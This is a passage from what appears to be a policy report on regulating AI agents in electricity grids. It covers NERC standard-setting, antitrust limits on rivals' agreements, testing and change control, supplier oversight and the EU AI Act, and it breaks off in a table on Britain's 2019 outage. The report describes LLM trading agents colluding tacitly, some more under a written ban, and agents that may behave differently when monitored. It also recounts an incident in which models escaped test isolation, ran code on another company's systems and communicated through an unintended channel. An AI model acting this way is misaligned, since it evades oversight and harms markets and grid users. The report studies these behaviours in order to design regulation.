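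| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. The enforced rule reduced collusion in all six pairings.

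The researchers explain this with a simple condition. If collusion earns a firm an extra Δ*π* per round, *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and *S* is the expected cost of that penalty, then fines deter a purely selfish agent when

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

In the earlier example of two batteries, each battery earned an extra $900 per auction by keeping the price high. If a regulator caught one such auction in four, the penalty would have to be at least $3,600 to cancel that gain. The agent does not need to understand or accept the rule, so the condition applies equally to a learning bidder and a language model.

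The size of the effect is uncertain. The collusion score measured how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each market was, and the enforcement program penalised largely the same things, so the agents may partly have learned to look competitive. Their total profits fell by 16 per cent, but that could reflect the fines as well as stronger competition. The program issued 427 fines over the 90 runs, so the agents often went on colluding until it punished them. The researchers acknowledge that two firms are a very simple market and that agents could learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. The models are also well behind today's best.

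Garra's simulated sellers also responded more to the prospect of paying damages than to a written warning. On this evidence, a regulator shouldn't accept a sentence in an agent's instructions as proof that the operator complies.

### Regulating results or designs

The Texas rule mainly regulates results. ERCOT can measure a site's demand where it connects to the grid, and the owner can meet the requirement with better batteries, different settings or a learning agent. This lets each firm find the cheapest method, and the rule doesn't go out of date when the software changes.

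The weakness is that no one can see whether a site complies until a disturbance happens. After a failure, the owner has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to submit a plan and normally 180 more to carry it out, though ERCOT can disconnect a site that poses an imminent risk. The rule also bans two specific designs, probably because an inspector can look for them before anything goes wrong. They are the counter and protection that disconnects a site because of a single instantaneous frequency reading.

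Design rules such as Britain's random delay are easier to check, because a laboratory can test one charger and approve the model. But the regulator must then predict how the whole fleet will behave, and Germany's regulators got this wrong when solar power grew. Agents that update over the internet would be much quicker to correct than Germany's solar inverters, but a faulty update could spread just as quickly.

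Results are hard to regulate when no single firm produces them. A high price may depend on what several bidders do, and each can blame the others. The enforcement program in the Cournot experiment avoided this problem because it could fine a firm based on market patterns alone, but few courts would accept such evidence by itself. For pricing, regulators may therefore have to rely more on market design, as Spain's power exchange did when it stopped ranking orders by arrival time.

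A reasonable default is for regulators to set rules on results that an instrument can measure at one firm's connection, and to also ban design faults that have already caused trouble.

### How alike agents should be

Leaving agents free to differ, as the German problem could suggest rules should, may not produce variety, because competing firms often buy the same product, as many Australian battery owners do. A mixture of software does not always help either. In the Cournot experiment without a rule, the average collusion score was 3.2 for pairs of different models and 3.0 for pairs of the same model.

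Some requirements have to be identical for every agent. Two aircraft must use the same messages to choose opposite directions, and data centres must all tolerate the same minimum disturbance. But the moment or level at which agents act needs to vary. A single rule can achieve this if it depends on something that differs between agents, such as a random number, a transponder address or a value that the grid company assigns. Every British charger can run the same code and still start at a different second, and the regulator only has to check one rule.

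Fixed differences are not always fair, though. A solar owner with a cut-off at 50.25 Hz loses output in disturbances that don't affect an owner with a cut-off at 51 Hz. This matters little when such disturbances are rare. But if a rule assigned fixed places in a queue to rival batteries that trade every five minutes, the firm at the back would lose money every day. Drawing new random numbers each time would share the burden more evenly. But where a few seconds are worth money, an operator could gain by redrawing until its agent got a good number, so the grid company would have to make the draw itself.

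## Getting the rule adopted when competitors help to write it

A rule that shares out delays or lost income gives every operator a reason to influence it. Operators on the American grid can do so because their engineers draft the reliability standards and their companies vote on the text before FERC receives it.

### From a request to a binding standard

Anyone can start the process by sending NERC a *standard authorization request*, a form that describes a problem and the scope of a possible standard. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) sets out the steps that follow. The Standards Committee decides whether to accept the request, usually after 30 days of public comment, and appoints a drafting team of industry experts. NERC's staff advise the team but have no vote on it. The committee can send a draft back or disband the team, but it cannot order changes to the technical content.

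The first full draft is normally open for comment for at least 45 days, with a ballot in the last ten. If the draft fails, the team can revise it and try again as often as it likes, unless the committee ends the project. NERC's board of trustees can then adopt or reject the standard but can't amend it. FERC can approve it or remand it (send it back). The drafting team has the most control over the wording because those who consider the draft after it can mostly only accept or reject it.

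Ballots can delay a standard for years. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) records four votes on a revised standard for protecting substations from physical attack. Approval rose from 12 per cent in July 2024 to 47, 57 and finally 79 per cent in May 2026. Another draft, which only required companies to report large losses of solar, wind and battery output, won 32 per cent in 2023 and 91 per cent in January 2026. It reached the board more than five years after NERC's report on the disturbance that prompted it. By contrast, a cybersecurity revision that FERC ordered in June 2025, with a deadline, passed its final ballot the following March.

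### How the votes count

A draft passes if at least 75 per cent of the registered voters respond and the weighted vote in favour reaches two-thirds. NERC sorts voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, electricity marketers and large customers. It averages the share of yes votes across the segments, giving equal weight to each segment in which at least ten members vote and less weight to the others. Abstentions don't affect the result, and neither do negative votes without a written comment.

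In one case in NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 346 voters are in favour and 116 against, which is 75 per cent support by headcount but only 68.6 per cent after weighting. The largest segment casts 240 votes, while several others cast ten each. If two voters in a ten-vote segment switched from yes to no, support would fall to 66.1 per cent and the standard would fail, whereas 38 voters in the largest segment would have to switch to defeat it.

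The weighting stops the most numerous companies from outvoting everyone else, but it gives a few firms in a small segment a lot of influence. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a task force paper on reforming the process, reports that four of the ten segments have never had enough voters for full weight. The two customer segments are persistently short of members. A data centre company would most naturally join the segment for large customers, where ten such companies could supply the full weight on their own.

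A corporate family gets one vote per segment, so a utility group that owns power lines, power plants and a trading business can cast several votes. Some companies told the task force that such groups can dominate ballots. Firms that supply bidding or control software have no segment of their own, although their customers can vote.

### Ten years to a rule on inverters

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused a series of faults on high-voltage lines. After one of them, the grid lost nearly 1,200 MW of solar power. NERC found that many inverters had misread the distorted voltage as a sudden drop in frequency and disconnected at once. The inverters were following fixed logic, and their plants were still connected to a working grid.

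NERC responded with alerts, voluntary guidelines and a narrow revision of an older standard, but similar losses continued. By October 2023, FERC could cite 12 NERC reports on how inverters behaved in disturbances, according to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). That month, FERC issued Order No. 901, which required new standards for solar, wind and battery plants. Standards for ride-through and other performance were due in November 2024, those for data sharing and model checks in November 2025, and those for planning and operating studies in November 2026.

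NERC's usual process failed to produce an agreed ride-through standard in time. In 2024 its board completed the standard with a special power it had held for more than a decade but never used. FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2024) recounts that industry comments at a NERC technical conference persuaded NERC to drop requirements stricter than those in an existing engineering standard for inverters. FERC had asked NERC to consider exempting older plants from the voltage requirements if their hardware could not comply. After the conference, NERC extended the exemption to the frequency requirements.

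| Stage of the ride-through standard | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the California disturbance to FERC's order | August 2016 to October 2023 | 7 years 2 months |
| Drafting, ballots and board adoption | October 2023 to November 2024 | 1 year |
| FERC's review | November 2024 to July 2025 | 9 months |
| Notice before the standard took effect | July 2025 to October 2026 | 14 months |

Drafting and voting took only about one of the ten years. Most of the delay came before anyone ordered a mandatory standard, though in that period industry committees also worked on the voluntary guidelines NERC relied on.

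Full compliance is still years away. Owners of existing plants have until about October 2027 to claim the hardware exemption. According to NERC's *Statement on FERC July Open Meeting*, NERC must send FERC an assessment 18 months after that window closes, which would be around April 2029. Under a related standard, owners have until the start of 2030 to finish installing the recorders that show how each plant behaved in a disturbance. The data and modelling standards, which FERC approved in February 2026, have their own phase-in periods.

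### Software changes faster than standards

The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared ten months after the California disturbance. Regulating one known fault in inverters therefore took longer than language-model agents have existed. Firms rarely publish how often they update their grid software, but a supplier that released a new version every month would have released 14 during the ride-through standard's notice period alone. An agent that keeps learning could change every day.

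Other sectors have been no faster when a rule required new equipment.

| Rule | Event that showed the need | Operators had to comply by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter ride-through, US | Disturbance in August 2016 | October 2026, with exemptions | 10 years |
| Positive train control, US | Collision in September 2008 | December 2020 | 12 years |
| Improved TCAS II logic, Europe | Collision in July 2002 | December 2015 | 13 years |
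| First data centre standards, US | Disturbance in July 2024 | Not yet binding | Over 2 years so far |

NERC's work on data centres shows that a deadline can speed up drafting. The Standards Committee accepted the request on 18 March 2026 (Henry, 2026, *Large Load Accelerated Action Plan*). NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) allowed 30 days for comments on the first drafts, instead of the usual 45, and scheduled the first ballots for September. NERC had to file its proposal with FERC by 31 December, just over nine months after the committee accepted the request. It saved some of the time by leaving the hardest question, ride-through, for later.

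A standard for agents could avoid some of this delay by fixing the duty and letting the grid operator set the numerical limits. For example, it could require every battery to obey a published limit on how fast its output may change, and let the grid operator adjust that limit each season. Software changes would not require a new ballot. The grid operator would need to be independent of the battery owners, and a firm would need a way to challenge a limit that favoured its rivals.

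### How aviation uses industry standards

Aviation regulators often write the legal requirement and leave the detailed technical standard to an industry body. The regulator then accepts that standard as one way to prove compliance. A manufacturer can usually propose another method if it can show the result is as good. A NERC standard, by contrast, itself becomes law once FERC approves it.

The FAA used this approach for remote identification, which requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location. It published the rule in January 2021 and accepted an ASTM standard as a means of compliance in August 2022. The FAA can accept an updated version the same way, without rewriting its regulation. But it still depended on the industry's timetable, since it accepted the standard only five weeks before manufacturers had to comply.

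ASTM limits producers' control of a committee by not letting them outnumber the other voters. Small operators and the public may still not take part, because the work requires time and technical staff.

Firms have less freedom to use another method when their agents have to work together. A drone company can choose how its agent plans a route, but the agent can't use a message format that rivals' services can't read. EASA accepts ASTM's F3548 as a way for drone traffic services to meet parts of the U-space rules. If a regulator accepted two incompatible standards for exchanging flight plans, every firm could comply and their drones could still conflict. The regulator therefore has to accept a single method for the messages or ensure that the methods work together.

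### When rivals may agree on how agents behave

When competitors write technical rules together, competition law applies to what they agree. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between firms whose aim or effect is to restrict competition. An agreement can still be lawful if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

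Technical standards get more favourable treatment. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally does not restrict competition if four conditions hold: anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms, and compliance is voluntary. The last condition is a problem for a common rule on agents, which works only if everyone follows it. If firms make such a rule binding by private agreement, they lose the guidelines' assurance and have to defend the rule's effects on competition.

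In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over a technical agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three had agreed on the size of tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that reduces diesel pollution, and on how far a car should travel between refills. This kept them from competing to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their standardising the filler neck or jointly developing software to control the AdBlue dose.

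It is therefore safer to agree on a connection or a minimum than on a maximum. A battery owner that accepts a minimum ride-through time can still build a battery that exceeds it, but accepting a maximum output or speed means giving up a way to compete.

American law draws similar distinctions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts need little further inquiry to condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output, but they usually weigh the benefits and harms of a technical standard. In *Allied Tube* (1988), steel companies had recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic electrical conduit. The proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held that the companies were not immune from antitrust law, even though many governments routinely adopted the association's code.

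Regulation only partly protects firms from antitrust liability. Section 215 contains no antitrust exemption, and in *Otter Tail* (1973) the Supreme Court applied antitrust law to a power company despite federal regulation of its business. A firm that obeys a FERC-approved standard has a strong defence because federal law requires it to comply. Under state regulation, private firms are generally immune only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how they carry it out. EU law similarly protects firms when legislation compels their conduct, but not when it only encourages it.

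NERC's antitrust guidelines bar participants from discussing prices, internal costs or how to divide up customers. They also forbid using standards work to give any company or group a competitive advantage. Participants may discuss reliability standards and their effects on markets, and NERC refers questions about the guidelines to its general counsel. A team drafting rules for AI agents would need care, because it can't judge a limit on agents without knowing how much the limit would cost firms. NERC could collect each firm's figures confidentially and show the team only totals.

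### The same ramp limit, public and private

Suppose ten rival batteries of 150 MW each are idle in the early evening. Solar output falls, and the region needs another 1,200 MW within five minutes. The batteries offer power at $110 per megawatt-hour, and gas plants offer it at $300. Without a limit, the batteries can supply all 1,200 MW and the price is $110.

Now suppose every battery follows a ramp limit of 20 MW a minute. Each can add 100 MW in five minutes, and together they can add 1,000 MW. Gas plants have to supply the other 200 MW, so the price rises to $300 for everyone, including the batteries. The limit prevents a sudden jump in output, but it also works like a cartel's production quota.

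If a regulator consults and then adopts the limit because the grid can't safely absorb more than 200 MW a minute from these batteries, the higher price is a cost of keeping the grid stable. Owners can lawfully obey the limit without agreeing anything among themselves. A company that thinks the limit is too strict can object and can usually appeal.

If the ten owners agree privately on the same 20 MW, they restrict output in a way that raises the price. In the EU, their agreement would probably be void and expose them to fines unless they could prove that its benefits justified it. In the United States, they could face damages claims and even criminal charges. They would argue that the limit protects the grid, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. Informal support from officials would not protect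 them either, because the court held in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that oil companies gained no immunity even if government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

The owners can study the hazard together, provided they restrict the data they share, and ask a regulator to impose the 20 MW limit. American law generally protects genuine lobbying even when the aim is to harm a competitor. But the owners should not start following the limit together while they wait for the regulator's decision. In Australia, they could also ask the competition authority to authorise an agreement in advance on public-benefit grounds.

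The regulator still has to check the number. If the grid could safely absorb 300 MW a minute, each battery could ramp at 30 MW a minute and reach its full 150 MW in time, and the price would stay at $110. The owners would have little reason to point this out.

### Expertise and self-interest

The strongest reason to involve operators is that they know how their equipment fails. Six grid operators asked FERC to make the owners of older plants supply detailed computer models even where the manufacturer no longer supported them. NERC replied that the owners would have to build the models by stressing their plants, which could endanger the grid, a danger that a regulator working alone might have missed. FERC gave "due weight" to NERC's expertise and kept the owners' exemption, partly because simpler models were available.

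But this exemption and the one for ride-through both favour existing plants. A newcomer has to buy equipment that complies from the start, while an established competitor may keep using a plant that doesn't. Both exemptions have a technical reason, so they don't prove that incumbents wrote the rules for their own benefit. The coming assessment of the ride-through exemptions should give a better idea of how much they reduce reliability.

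The ballot results don't show why support for the reporting standard rose from 32 to 91 per cent. The drafters may have corrected real mistakes, or they may have removed duties that companies disliked. To tell the difference, a regulator needs to see what the drafters removed from each version and who asked them to. NERC publishes comments and the drafting team's responses, which helps outsiders check this.

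The task force considered paying an outside firm to draft standards, which would have reduced the industry's direct control. It noted that few contractors have the range of skills needed, and many companies wanted to keep industry experts on the drafting teams. NERC's current reform plan would gather comments earlier and use ballots mainly to confirm agreement at the end. It would also combine the two customer voting segments and merge the segments for generators and marketers, which would leave some corporate families with fewer votes. NERC is also exploring whether AI could write a "version zero" of a standard for the experts to revise. It plans to put the new rules to its board in spring 2027, so the later standards for data centres may be among the first to go through the new process.

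## Testing agents, monitoring them and reaching their suppliers

A regulator can enforce a standard only if it can tell whether agents comply. One laboratory test may be enough for a car charger, but the behaviour of an agent that bids or dispatches power depends on its data, its latest update and what its rivals are doing.

### Approving one version

Grid companies already check equipment that they can't try out in a real emergency. Before a power plant connects, its owner supplies a computer model of how the plant responds to disturbances, and engineers run it in a simulation of the surrounding network. They can later *validate* the model by replaying a recorded disturbance and comparing the model's response with the plant's actual response. A good match is evidence that the model is accurate for similar disturbances, but provides little evidence about events unlike any on record.

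The timetable for these checks suits machines that rarely change. MOD-026-1, a NERC standard on models of generators' voltage controls, normally lets owners wait ten years between checks. An agent updated monthly would go through 120 versions in that time.

A regulator therefore has to specify what it has approved. For the aircraft system ACAS X, this includes a fixed table of scores. For a learning system, it would include the code, the settings and the trained weights, the numbers that determine the system's output. A language-model agent also depends on its written instructions, the programs it can call and the data it can read. If these are all files on the operator's own computers, an inspector can record a digital fingerprint of them and later check that nothing has changed. But if the agent calls a model on a supplier's servers, the operator usually knows only the version name, and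 suppliers regularly retire old versions.

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when the model has not changed, so one successful run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent never fails in *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result holds only for the conditions tested.

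An agent may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with fixed logic that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution until the test ended. To check for this in language-model agents, Reid and colleagues suggest repeating a task and changing only the part of the agent's instructions about whether it is being monitored. If the agent's behaviour changes, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in service.

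### Changes that bypass change control

NERC's CIP-010, one of the grid's cybersecurity standards, requires owners of the more important control systems to record a baseline of each system's operating system, installed software, security patches and open network ports. They must authorise any change to the baseline and check that the system's security controls still work. For the most critical systems, they must also test changes beforehand where possible and look for unauthorised ones at least every 35 days.

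This process was not written with AI in mind. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier's model update can change how a tool behaves without affecting the baseline. The same can happen when a supplier turns on a new feature in a product the utility approved years ago, or when an employee connects an approved tool to new data. Ampyx Cyber sells consulting on such problems, but the gap follows from what a baseline contains.

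| Change | Would the baseline normally show it? |
|---|---|
| The utility installs a new version of a dispatch program on its own server | Yes |
| Somebody installs an unauthorised patch | Yes |
| The supplier updates a model on the supplier's servers | No |
| An employee rewrites the agent's instructions | No |
| The agent adjusts its own weights after a day's operation | No |
| An employee connects the agent to a new weather forecast | Only if this adds software or opens a network port |

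The process could also miss a dangerous change that does alter the baseline, because the required tests check security controls such as passwords and malware protection. An update could leave these intact and still make a battery disconnect sooner during a voltage dip. The standard also covers only certain systems of firms on NERC's register, so a trading firm's bidding program will often be outside it. For now, utilities mostly keep their critical control systems out of the cloud, which limits the danger. They do so partly because NERC's cybersecurity standards are hard to meet there.

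A rule for agents could define a change by its effects instead. After every update, the operator would run the agent through a fixed set of simulated disturbances and compare its responses with those of the approved version. If the responses differed by more than a set tolerance, the new version would need approval. An agent that learns continuously would need this test on a schedule, or a simple supervisor with fixed limits, like the one for driving software on European trains.

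### Passing alone and failing in company

None of these tests shows what happens when rivals' agents share the system. Suppose a region has 100 MW too much supply, and *n* identical batteries each measure the whole surplus, absorb 30 per cent of it, and then measure again. Each round multiplies the imbalance by (1 − 0.3*n*).

| Batteries | At the start | After one round | After two | After three |
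|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 70 MW | 49 MW | 34 MW |
| 3 | 100 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
| 6 | 100 MW | −80 MW | 64 MW | −51 MW |
| 7 | 100 MW | −110 MW | 121 MW | −133 MW |

A minus sign means a shortage. One battery corrects the surplus slowly, and three correct it almost perfectly. Six overshoot, but the swings shrink over time. With seven the swings grow, even though each battery is an exact copy of one that passed its test. An approval would therefore have to limit how much capacity in a region may use the agent, or let the grid operator weaken each agent's response as more of them connect.

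Something similar has happened with fixed logic. In September 2019, AEMO halved the permitted output of five solar farms in Victoria and New South Wales because simulations had shown that they could make the voltage swing after a fault. Each farm had already gone through the normal connection process. AEMO lifted the limit in April 2020, after the inverter manufacturer SMA found better settings and engineers tested them. The owners lost output, but AEMO had found the problem before it caused a blackout.

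To find such problems, Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in an isolated test environment and gradually making it more realistic. Testers should also introduce faults, such as late messages or contradictory data, and see whether the group stops them from spreading or makes them worse. Testing every combination is impractical. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group needs many runs because the results vary. A regulator could start by testing the largest operators' agents and many copies of the most popular product. The agents may also adapt to one another, so a good result can go out of date even without a software update.

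Confidentiality is the other obstacle. A battery owner's bidding strategy is a trade secret, so no firm can test its agent against its rivals' real ones. A firm can instead use invented but plausible rivals or copies of its own agent, but Reid and colleagues consider this less reliable. They would prefer an agreement that requires joint tests in a shared environment, with results that all participants can see.

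Sharing all the results would be unwise for firms that bid against each other, because a firm that watched a rival's agent through thousands of simulated evenings could learn exactly when it lowers its price, which would make tacit collusion easier. A neutral body, such as the grid operator, could instead run sealed copies of the agents. It would tell each firm whether the group had passed and how its own agent had behaved, and keep the rest private. AEMO similarly lets developers test a model of their plant in a simulation of the whole grid without seeing the details of other plants, but that tool simulates electrical equipment, not trading strategies. A sealed copy also shows only what an agent does, so finding the cause of a failure might still require the supplier's help.

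The test environment has to be secure as well. Ampyx Cyber describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during cybersecurity tests. They ran code on the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and communicated with each other through an internal software tool that was not intended for that use. Bidding agents would not be working on hacking tasks, as these models were, but a joint test of rival bidders would still be misleading if they could communicate through a channel that the testers didn't know about.

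### Europe's register of trading algorithms

Testing can't cover every situation, so a regulator also has to monitor agents in service, which requires knowing which firms use them. The EU requires firms that trade energy by algorithm to declare it, even if they use a simple product bought from a supplier. According to ACER, only 671 of the 21,169 firms on the EU's register of energy market participants (about 3 per cent) had declared algorithmic trading by early 2026. Yet automated systems accounted for 70 per cent of the volume traded on the EPEX exchange in 2024.

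The register counts firms and the EPEX figure measures energy traded, so together they don't show that most firms are breaking the rule. If five firms out of 100 used bots and each traded 45 times as much as each of the other 95, bots would account for 70 per cent of the volume. The register also covers gas and electricity across the EU, while EPEX is a single power exchange. The EPEX figure is from an earlier year and comes from outside analyses that ACER cites. Those analyses may not define automation as the law does, which excludes, for example, software that only passes orders to an exchange.

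Many of the registered firms also trade rarely or not at all. Only 2,812 were active on organised markets in the first quarter of 2026, including 1,655 in intraday electricity trading, where bots are especially useful. The 671 would make up 24 per cent of active firms if all of them were active, and 41 per cent of intraday electricity traders if all of them traded there. ACER still considers the number of declarations low compared with what its market analysts see, and has reminded firms that failing to declare may be a breach. ACER is probably right that some firms have not declared their algorithms, but these figures are not enough to tell how many.

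From 29 October 2027, firms must report an identification code for the algorithm behind each transaction in standard contracts. ACER already receives more than 80 million transaction records a day. With the codes, its analysts could distinguish a firm's algorithms from each other and from its human traders, and check whether particular algorithms reacted to each other's prices.

The codes may also show which firms share software, depending on who assigns them. If each firm invents its own, as firms do under EU rules for financial markets, two rivals with the same product will report different codes. Regulators would also miss a software update if the code stayed the same. They would therefore need the supplier's name and the software version too, and could request both from the firms. Trading firms must keep records of their trading strategies and controls for five years.

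Some firms let clients send orders to an exchange through their trading accounts. ACER notes that the firm responsible for the strategy may then differ from the one that owns the account, and it has found cases where firms filled in this part of the register incorrectly. A regulator that relied on the account to identify the responsible firm could end up investigating the wrong firm's agent.

### New York's audit of utilities

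New York has started with the broader and simpler question of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI. Its Public Service Commission launched an audit on 17 September 2026, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). Utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and on the type of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November.

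The commission's concerns include privacy and the tendency of AI models to produce false information. Its chairman, Rory Christian, said that AI had already benefited New Yorkers but that any new tool carried risks. National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would provide the inventory.

This is a sensible first step, because a regulator can't test or compare agents it doesn't know about. But twice-yearly reports will miss many updates. The duty also falls on utilities, which mostly don't compete with each other on the same wires. A regulator that audits utilities will learn little about the software used by battery owners, power traders and data centres, which share the grid with their rivals.

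Connecticut may conduct a similar review. In October its attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator for one, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*. They want utilities to report each system's purpose and level of human oversight, and the review to cover outside vendors. Including vendors could show whether several utilities depend on the same supplier.

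### One supplier behind several rivals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a flaw in one widely used model can spread to all the applications built on it. It adds that even models from different developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Two rival battery owners could therefore buy different products and still have agents that misread the same unusual weather forecast.

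Backup systems may not help either. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that several agents built on one base model can all fail on the same input. If an operator used one agent to check another and both ran on the same model, the checker might approve the other agent's mistakes.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a rational attacker will concentrate on a shared supplier once enough firms depend on it. For example, if breaking into the supplier takes ten times the resources needed to break into one operator, the supplier becomes the better target when it serves more than ten similar operators. The argument is theoretical and concerns banks, but it doesn't depend on anything specific to banking.

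Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the common objections to using one algorithm for all decisions of a kind, such as hiring or lending, either fail or are not decisive in general. A power grid differs from these examples because it is more dangerous for a battery to stop if another stops at the same moment, whereas one lender's rejection of an applicant doesn't make another's more dangerous. Even on a grid, sharing a supplier has advantages, since one company can correct a fault for all its customers, as SMA did for the Australian solar farms.

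No single operator can manage the risk of a whole sector depending on the same few AI models. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British finance, observes that individual firms cannot see how far this dependence extends or fix it with their own controls. Financial regulators have therefore gained powers over suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets them oversee technology companies that many banks rely on, and in November 2025 they designated 19 for oversight, including the largest cloud providers. They can inspect these companies and make recommendations. If a company ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its service.

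Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties" in finance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) forecast that it would cover major AI providers by the end of 2026. Energy and transport regulators generally lack such powers, but Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let them designate critical suppliers to essential services and impose security duties on those suppliers. Those duties would help against hackers, but would not directly address the risk that a model working as its maker intended leads several rivals to make the same bad decision.

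### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on suppliers across many sectors. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including AI safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in automatic logging, and design it so that people can oversee it. The firm that uses the system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor it, and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

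For critical infrastructure, the supplier can usually assess its own compliance without an outside inspector, but it must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If an AI system continues to learn, changes that the supplier planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. A supplier that can predict how its agent will change can therefore update it without repeating the assessment.

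The Act does not require suppliers to test their products with those of their competitors, but it does require high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. A supplier could hardly show that a grid agent meets this requirement without considering how other agents respond to it.

It is unclear which grid agents count as high-risk. The Act's definition of a safety component covers parts whose failure endangers people or property, which could include an agent that controls high-voltage lines. However, its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function. On that reading, a program that watches for overloads would qualify, but one that the grid needs in order to function might not. A bidding program probably falls outside the category.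 So does simple fixed logic, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would not have covered the data centre counters in Virginia or the solar inverters in Germany.

The Act's critical infrastructure category includes road traffic but omits aviation and rail. The Act mostly does not apply directly to AI in the safety equipment of aircraft, drones and trains, but the European Commission must take the Act's main requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under aviation and rail law. This avoids putting a train computer through two separate approval systems, but it leaves the timing to each sector. An airline's scheduling agent or a railway's path-requesting agent is normally not safety equipment, so neither the critical infrastructure category nor these sector rules are likely to cover it.

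The duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products, such as lifts, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to sell early.

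Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to give technical information to firms that build products on their models. Makers of the most powerful models have also had to assess and reduce large-scale risks, which can include disruption of critical sectors. The Commission enforces these duties, so an energy regulator that suspected a fault in a model used by several battery owners would need its help to act against the model's maker.

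### Why American law mostly stops at the operator

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act. Section 215 does not normally cover software suppliers, because they don't use, own or operate the bulk power system. NERC's supply chain standard, CIP-013, requires utilities to plan how they will assess the suppliers of their more important control systems. The plan must address matters such as notice of security incidents, but the standard expressly does not cover the actual terms of supply contracts or whether suppliers keep to them.

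American transport law has more influence over suppliers. A company that makes collision avoidance computers for airliners needs the FAA's approval for its design and for major changes to it. FRA rules on positive train control require railroads to have contracts that make their suppliers immediately report safety-critical software changes. The duty falls on the railroad, but it produces the information that the grid's change-control standard can miss.

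| Agent | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent that controls high-voltage lines | May be high-risk, with duties on supplier and grid company from December 2027 | Duties on the grid company |
| Battery's bidding program | Probably not high-risk; duties on the trading firm under energy market law | Duties on the firm that sells the power |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Supplier needs approval under aviation law | Supplier needs FAA approval |
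| Train protection software | Supplier needs approval under rail law | Duties mostly on the railroad, which must pass some on by contract |

In Australia, suppliers of bidding services may share liability with their clients, but the energy regulator (AER) still addresses its advice on audits and logs mainly to the battery owners.

FERC could order NERC to develop a standard modelled on the FRA's rule. The standard might allow a registered operator to use an outside agent only if the contract guaranteed notice of updates, access to logs and a copy of the agent for joint tests. Today, a small battery owner that asked a large AI company for these terms would probably be refused. If every operator had to ask for them, the supplier would have to accept them or give up that market.

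## Investigating incidents and enforcing the rule within and across sectors

Contract terms on logs and updates matter most after a failure, when an investigator has to work out what each firm's agent did. The investigator may be trying to find the cause and prevent a repeat, or to establish that a rule was broken and penalise whoever broke it. Both kinds of investigation need much the same data, but a firm that fears a fine has less reason to hand it over. The power cuts in Britain in 2019 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025 show how difficult such investigations are even with conventional automation. Nothing in the official accounts of either event suggests that a learning system or a language model was involved.

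### Britain, 9 August 2019

Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) reconstructs how a lightning strike on a 400-kilovolt line north of London at 4:52 p.m. set off a series of generation losses. Such strikes are routine, and protective equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds and soon returned the line to service.

| Time after the strike | What stopped generating | Loss | Reason |
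|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | Small generators on local networks | 150 MW | Protection that reacts to a jolt in the voltage |
| About 1 second | Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm | 737 MW | Unstable voltage control |
| About 1 second | Steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant | 244 MW | Speed sensors disagreed |
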